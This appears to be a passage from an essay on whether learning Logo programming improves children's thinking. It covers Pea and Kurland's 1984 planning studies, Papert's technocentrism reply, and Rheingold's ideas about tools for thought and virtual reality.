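They usually chose Logo, a programming language whose development was led by Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT. In Logo a child steers a "turtle" that draws a line as it moves. The command `repeat 4 [forward 100 right 90]` draws a square. A child who wants an equilateral triangle might try `repeat 3 [forward 100 right 60]`, because the triangle's corners measure 60 degrees, but this draws half a hexagon. The turtle has to turn through the outside angle, 120 degrees. To fix the program, the child has to work out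 what was wrong with the idea behind it.

Roy Pea, a psychologist at the Bank Street College of Education in New York, told Education Week (1983) that everybody assumed children learned thinking skills just by programming in Logo. He and his colleague Midian Kurland had tested this assumption. In *Logo Programming and the Development of Planning Skills* (1984), they chose to study planning because programmers do so much of it, and because a bad plan is obvious when the program fails immediately.

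They ran two studies, each lasting a year, at a private school in Manhattan:

- In the first, the children learning Logo came from two classrooms of 25, one of 8- and 9-year-olds and the other of 11- and 12-year-olds. The comparison groups came from the same grades in the same school. The children had to plan a schedule of classroom chores.
- The second took place a year later with the same two teachers and had 32 children in each age group. This time the children gave commands to a robot on a computer screen, which carried out the chores.

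The researchers measured both the finished plans and how the children arrived at them. The children who had learned Logo did not plan better than the others in either study. With so few children, the studies could have missed a modest benefit, but they don't support the large one that many schools expected.

How the children had learned Logo also matters. Pea wrote that the older class had more group lessons and some set assignments, including work on planning ahead, but that both classes spent most of their time on individual projects. Pea and Kurland doubted that programming would discipline thinking by itself. They found it quite plausible that it could if a teacher used it to teach thinking skills explicitly, but said nobody had yet run that experiment.

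Teachers had once made the same claim for Latin, and the psychologist Edward Thorndike believed he had disproved it by 1924. Pea and Kurland also cited research by Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole, who found that literacy changed particular skills but not general mental ability. This finding is hard to reconcile with Rheingold's view that the spread of reading was the last great augmentation of human thought. The conflict is smaller if the benefit of reading comes mainly from the books people can then read.

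In another 1984 paper, Pea and Kurland warned that "technoromantic" ideas might become part of the school curriculum before anyone had checked them. Schools were teaching young children programming mainly for its supposed effect on their minds, and only secondarily as a skill.

### Papert's reply

In *Computer Criticism vs. Technocentric Thinking*, Papert (1987) answered that asking about "the effect" of Logo was the wrong question. He called such thinking technocentric because it puts the machine at the center and leaves out the people using it. He compared the question to asking whether wood produces good houses, when the result depends on the carpenter's skill and the design.

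He criticized experiments in which one group gets a treatment, another doesn't, and everything else stays the same. He accepted that this method works for many drugs. But if hospital patients take a fertility drug and have no babies, doctors shouldn't conclude that the drug is useless, since other necessary conditions were missing. Likewise, failing to build an igloo in Boston in midsummer teaches a person little about ice as a building material.

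Papert described a science class in New York where the conditions were better. The teacher, George Franz, asked students to build clocks. Some used running sand, some used pendulums and some wrote Logo programs. The computer was one material among several, but it let students time very short events and made them more interested in calibrating their clocks. Some students who had avoided variables, a basic idea in programming, asked about them because they needed one.

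Papert also objected to the choice of planning. Many of the children he had watched did not plan their programs. They worked by trial and intuition, and for some, Logo was the first chance to do mathematics that way. In *New Theories for New Learnings* (The Daily Papert, 2026), an older text now available online, he complained that Pea and Kurland had credited him with a view he didn't hold. He wrote that any influence of programming on thinking would not be a direct result of learning to program.

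Papert had a fair case on planning, because Pea and Kurland took that benefit from a list by Wallace Feurzeig and others, who also stressed teaching more than he did. But Papert had encouraged high hopes. Pea and Kurland quote him as writing in 1980 that children who teach a computer to think begin to explore "how they themselves think", and many teachers took him to mean that this would happen without much instruction.

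Papert's appeal to classroom culture is more troublesome. He was right that a failure under one set of conditions is weak evidence about others, which is also why he could welcome a positive result from the same kind of experiment at Kent State University. But if a supporter of Logo can blame every failure on the classroom, no failure can count against Logo. To make his claim testable, Papert would have had to say in advance what Franz's students should be able to do that other students could not. Stanford University lists a reply to Papert that Pea published in the same journal later in 1987.

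The Logo studies are weaker evidence against Engelbart than they might seem, because he claimed that people would do better work while using a better tool, whereas Pea and Kurland tested whether children who had used one tool would do better at a different task. A calculator helps with long division even if its owner is no better at mental arithmetic afterward. The Neo-Whorfian hypothesis is about whole cultures over long periods, so a year-long classroom study could hardly settle it. The studies do undermine the hope that learning a formal language will make people more logical in general, but Rheingold had not relied on that hope. He expected "computer literacy" to disappear as machines became easier to use, and thought the skills of the future would have little to do with operating them.

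### From expert systems to virtual reality

Brenda Laurel, one of the younger designers in *Tools for Thought*, wanted to combine an expert system with sights and sounds so that people could learn what it was like to fly a spaceship or be a blue whale. AI would run the artificial world while the person explored it. Rheingold clearly liked the idea, which anticipates the subject of his *Virtual Reality* (1991), computer-generated worlds that a person can seem to enter.

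A reviewer of *Virtual Reality* thought Rheingold was predicting that virtual reality would replace AI as the frontier of computing. That would fit his preference for machines that enlarge a person's experience over machines that think alone, but it is the reviewer's interpretation and goes further than anything in Rheingold's chapter on Barr. The prediction has held up poorly, since AI programs now write a great deal of software and most people still work without a headset.

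In 1999, Rheingold returned to the earlier subject for the revised edition of *Tools for Thought*, which MIT Press published in 2000. He interviewed Engelbart, Laurel and Barr, along with two other pioneers of personal computing, Bob Taylor and Alan Kay.
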